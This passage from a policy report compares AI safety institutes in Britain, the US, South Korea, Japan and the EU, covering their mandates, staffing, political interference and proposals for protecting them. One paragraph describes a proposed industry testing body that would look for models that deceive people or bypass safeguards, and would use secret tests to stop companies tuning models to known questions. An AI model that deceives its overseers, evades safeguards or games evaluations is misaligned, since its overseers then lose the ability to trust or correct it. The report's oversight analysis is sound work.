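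- It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.
- It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which is the kind of body that checks products on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.
- The Commission has to give it adequate staff, money and technical resources.

Under the Commission's proposal, the Office would supervise a system only if the system and its model came from the same provider (the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). The final text, as summarized by the European Parliament, also covers systems and models from different companies in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot avoid the Office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in different subsidiaries. National authorities kept responsibility for some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions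 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*).

The omnibus thus weakened the AI Act, at least for a time, but strengthened the AI Office. The Office gained its new powers through the Commission's campaign to simplify and lighten the rules, since one supervisor in Brussels is simpler for a large company than 27 national ones. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) likewise presents the clearer supervisory role as a central part of the regulation.

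More powers could still leave the Office less time to test frontier models. In 2024 the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, before anyone expected it to also supervise chatbots and search engines. The duty to provide the Office with resources is meant to deal with this, and few public bodies benefit from such a duty, but the Commission itself will judge what is "adequate".

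### What the laws fixed and what they left open

| Measure | South Korea | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Minister may operate an institute | Rests on a government decision, inside a statutory agency | Commission decision; the act requires the function |
| Name | Unchanged, with "safety" | Unchanged, with "safety" | Unchanged, never had "safety" |
| Mandate | Set broadly by the act; public complaints and tests for Korean companies added | Set by government; more emphasis on security planned | Set by the act; widened in 2026 |
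| Money | Part of a 27.4 billion won line planned for 2027 | 380 million yen in a 2024 supplementary budget | Commission must provide adequate resources |
| Staff and leadership | Six technical evaluators; same director since 2024 | About 30 in late 2025; plans for 60, then about 200 | More than 140 planned in 2024; same head through the change of Commission |
| Freedom to publish | No general duty to publish its test results | Guides and annual reports | Rules and guidance; confidentiality duties cover company information |

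All three institutes still exist and have kept their names and core mandates, which is a better record than that of the British and American institutes. Their legal basis explains only part of this. Japan's institute has done about as well as South Korea's even though no article of law is devoted to it, and neither has yet faced a leader who wanted to get rid of it.

A place in the statute did not bring the Korean institute money either. The act has an article on the institute, but it has only six evaluators. Japan's institute has no such article, but Prime Minister Takaichi has promised to multiply its staff. A successor who lost interest could easily drop that promise, because it is in a plan and not in a law. South Korea's institute would keep its article if a new government lost interest, but the article does not require anyone to hire more evaluators.

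The laws differ most in what a hostile government would have to do to end the work. South Korea's minister could stop operating the institute without a vote in the Assembly, and Japan's cabinet could do the same. The bill that the House Science Committee approved would require the US center to test models, which would bind a minister more tightly than South Korea's act does. In the EU, the Commission would have to win over the Parliament and most national governments to remove the duty to supervise general-purpose models. The omnibus took them more than seven months, though all of them broadly wanted it. Without those votes, the Commission could still leave posts unfilled and open no investigations.

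## Proposals to protect an institute, and what each would cost

Any plan to protect an AI safety institute can be tested against four events since early 2025. Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit in February 2025. The White House reportedly pushed Collin Burns out of the US center in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports on models. In September Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute. None of the main proposals would have prevented all four.

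| Proposal | Loss of bias work (UK) | Burns's exit (US) | Pause in reports (US) | Loss of access to a model (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Only if the law listed bias | No | Only if it required publication | Only with a power to demand models |
| Multi-year money | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed-term director | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Duty to publish | No | No | Yes, for unclassified results | No |
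| Host outside the ministry | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Charity or contracted research center | No | No | In part | No |
| Industry-funded standards body | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Security framing | No, it caused the loss | No | No | No |

### A statute for the British institute

Keir Starmer's government told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a law would have made the institute harder to close, but companies could still have refused to share their models.

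ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator under the science department, with the power to enforce safety standards. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (mid-2026), Ritchie agreed that Britain needs a regulator but wanted to keep it separate from the institute. Companies might tell the institute less if it could punish them, so Ritchie proposed strict limits on what it could pass to the regulator.

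Ritchie also doubted that developers' goodwill would last. The institute now tests their models for free, but if a company releases a model despite a government warning, the warning could be used against the company in a negligence case. As models become more dangerous, companies may prefer not to learn what the tests would find.

Ministers have since avoided saying whether the institute will get statutory powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October. A year later the government still could not agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

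The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, took up the idea again on 18 November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a "power to stop". The day before, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers, which would make it less vulnerable when one of them stops cooperating.

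A power to demand models would have given Britain a legal response to Anthropic in September, but Britain probably still would not have obtained the model if Washington had told the company to withhold it.

A detailed statute would also limit ministers' freedom to make useful changes. Kyle removed bias from the remit without a vote, but he also added a criminal misuse team without one. If the law listed the institute's duties, a future minister might have to wait for parliamentary time before giving it an urgent new task.

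### Money, directors and publication

Multi-year funding is the easiest protection to promise but the least relevant to the four events, since a shortage of money caused none of them. Britain already has a plan for the institute's budget up to 2029/30, but the department can revise it. A stronger version would take the institute out of the yearly budget altogether, as Congress did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. That arrangement protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but not from a hostile official chosen by the president. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. Funding a body this way also makes it harder for legislators to correct it if it goes wrong.

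A fixed term for the director would deal more directly with what happened to Burns, provided the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. Such limits have become harder to impose in the United States. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh warned in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, would significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. *Slaughter* is the relevant one here because it arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court has previously given Congress more room to protect officials whom a department head appoints, as the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director, but it is uncertain whether limits on dismissing the director would survive now.

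A protected term would also bind the next government. If the Trump administration appointed a loyal director to a five-year term in 2027, a later administration with different views would have to work with that person until 2032.

A legal duty to publish would have done the most to prevent the pause in June. American law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to publish reports on the accidents it investigates, and British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to publish its forecasts. If the US center had a similar duty, with a deadline, officials could not stop its reports without breaking or changing the law.

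An institute that has to publish embarrassing results may receive fewer models to test, at least while sharing is voluntary. Some findings would also help attackers, so any sensible duty to publish would need an exception for them, which officials could stretch to withhold other results. The classified testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 already gives officials a way to withhold results, because a duty to publish would not cover them.

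### A host or partner outside the ministry

In November 2024 Kyle promised to make the British institute an arm's-length body. With its own board and legal duties, it might have resisted his later instruction on bias. But arm's-length status is weak protection by itself. Greasley and Hanretty tracked British arm's-length bodies, and more than half of them ended.

Some tests draw on government secrets, so a body outside government would need security clearances and secure facilities. It would probably also lose the direct line to the prime minister that the institute has had since July 2026.

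A less drastic option in the United States is to leave the agency where it is and create a charitable foundation to support it. The EPIC Act, a bipartisan bill of 2024, would have created one to raise private money for NIST. It could pay for fellowships, prizes and research that officials could not easily stop, but it could not protect the center's own director or reports. The main donors for AI testing would be AI companies or people who have made money from them. Under a similar arrangement, the National Institutes of Health ended a large trial of moderate drinking in 2018 because its staff had sought money for the trial from the alcohol industry, which paid through the agency's foundation.

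The other option is a federally funded research center, a private organization that works for an agency under a long-term contract. NIST already has one for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE. Employees of such a center are not civil servants, so the center could pay them more, and the 2025 dismissals of probationary staff would not have applied to them. But the agency decides what work to order and usually what happens to the results, so an official could still pause publication. Contracts can also end faster than government jobs. MITRE laid off more than 400 people in 2025 after the administration canceled some of its contracts.

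### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would do much of the US center's work. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, used as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees it.

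The new body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it came from or whether its developer released it openly. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks and biological threats, and look for signs that they deceive people or bypass safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write secret tests so that companies could not tune their models to known questions.

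In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that most of the watchdog's board members should be independent of the industry and that it should ideally start work before the end of the year.

Such a body would solve several of the US center's problems. It could pay salaries competitive with the companies', and it would not need money from Congress. No president would appoint its director, so a candidate's past job at Anthropic would matter much less. Its freedom to publish is harder to predict, because Hassabis asked developers to publish technical details of their models but did not say whether the body would have to publish its test results.

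The idea of a FINRA-like regulator for AI quickly drew support, including from Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that even David Sacks, who generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The administration was considering a similar watchdog, with industry input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

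The companies went ahead anyway, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of that month they reportedly planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided. The standards body most likely to open therefore lacks the federal supervision that Hassabis borrowed from the FINRA model.

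Government supervision matters legally as well as politically, because American courts generally let private bodies exercise public power only if a government agency supervises them. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), examines whether a FINRA for AI could be constitutional. An unsupervised authority would have to rely on contracts with its members, and a member that disliked a result could leave.

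FINRA's record with its own members is also a warning. Kahn cites a consulting firm that reviewed the first year in which FINRA could label risky brokerages "restricted" and found at least 13 that deserved the label. FINRA had applied it to none. Steele (2026) concluded in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. His company's part in the private body became public two months later.

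Another proposal would keep the industry's money but reduce its influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed that only neutral, non-industry money should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing tools. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the US institute's first chief technology officer. The three also pointed out that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

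Garcia and Siegel Singh, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from developers, accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, so that no company chooses its own auditor. Participation would be voluntary. Because the clearinghouse would be a federal body, a president could interfere with it much as the White House has with the US center. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, sees that kind of interference as a reason to avoid "a White House-controlled regulator" and rely on independent standards and audits instead.

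An industry body would also compete with the US center for staff and early access to models. Hassabis's essay names the national laboratories, but not the center, as partners.

### Security framing as protection

Britain and the United States have already tried presenting their institutes' work as security. Defenders of this framing say it gives politicians of different parties something to support and gives the institute access to people with classified knowledge. When Kyle renamed the British institute, the UK government promised in a press release that the institute would work with the national security community and build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

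The British institute had also got early access to the most sensitive models. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organizations to see both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is some evidence for the defenders, though the institute had also tested models before release under its old name. The access had limits too, since Britain had lost access to both models four days before the minister spoke.

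One objection to security framing is that it leaves out social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted fears that the government was moving from "safety" towards "national security". ITIF (2025) thought this overstated the change, because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. Both were partly right, since the institute had done little on bias but had no mandate to do more after Kyle's letter.

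The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned of a different problem, that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military and intelligence use before they were ready. It called for evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. A government buying AI for its armed forces also has its own reasons to welcome a good result.

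Describing an institute's work as national security can also lead officials to withhold its findings, although it does not always do so. The British institute has kept publishing results on American models under its new name. In the United States, officials carrying out a cybersecurity order reportedly paused the center's reports. The security label gave them a reason to stop publication that they would not have had for a study of biased hiring tools, for example.

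Critics also worry that the framing ties an institute to the current leader. Kyle's press release presented the new name as part of Starmer's "Plan for Change". Starmer left office 17 months later, and the institute gained money and status under Andy Burnham, so the link did it no visible harm. The American center under Trump is a harder case, because in June 2025 its security work came with a duty to defend American companies abroad. A Democratic president could keep the weapons tests and drop that duty, but would first have to decide whether the staff were still neutral testers.
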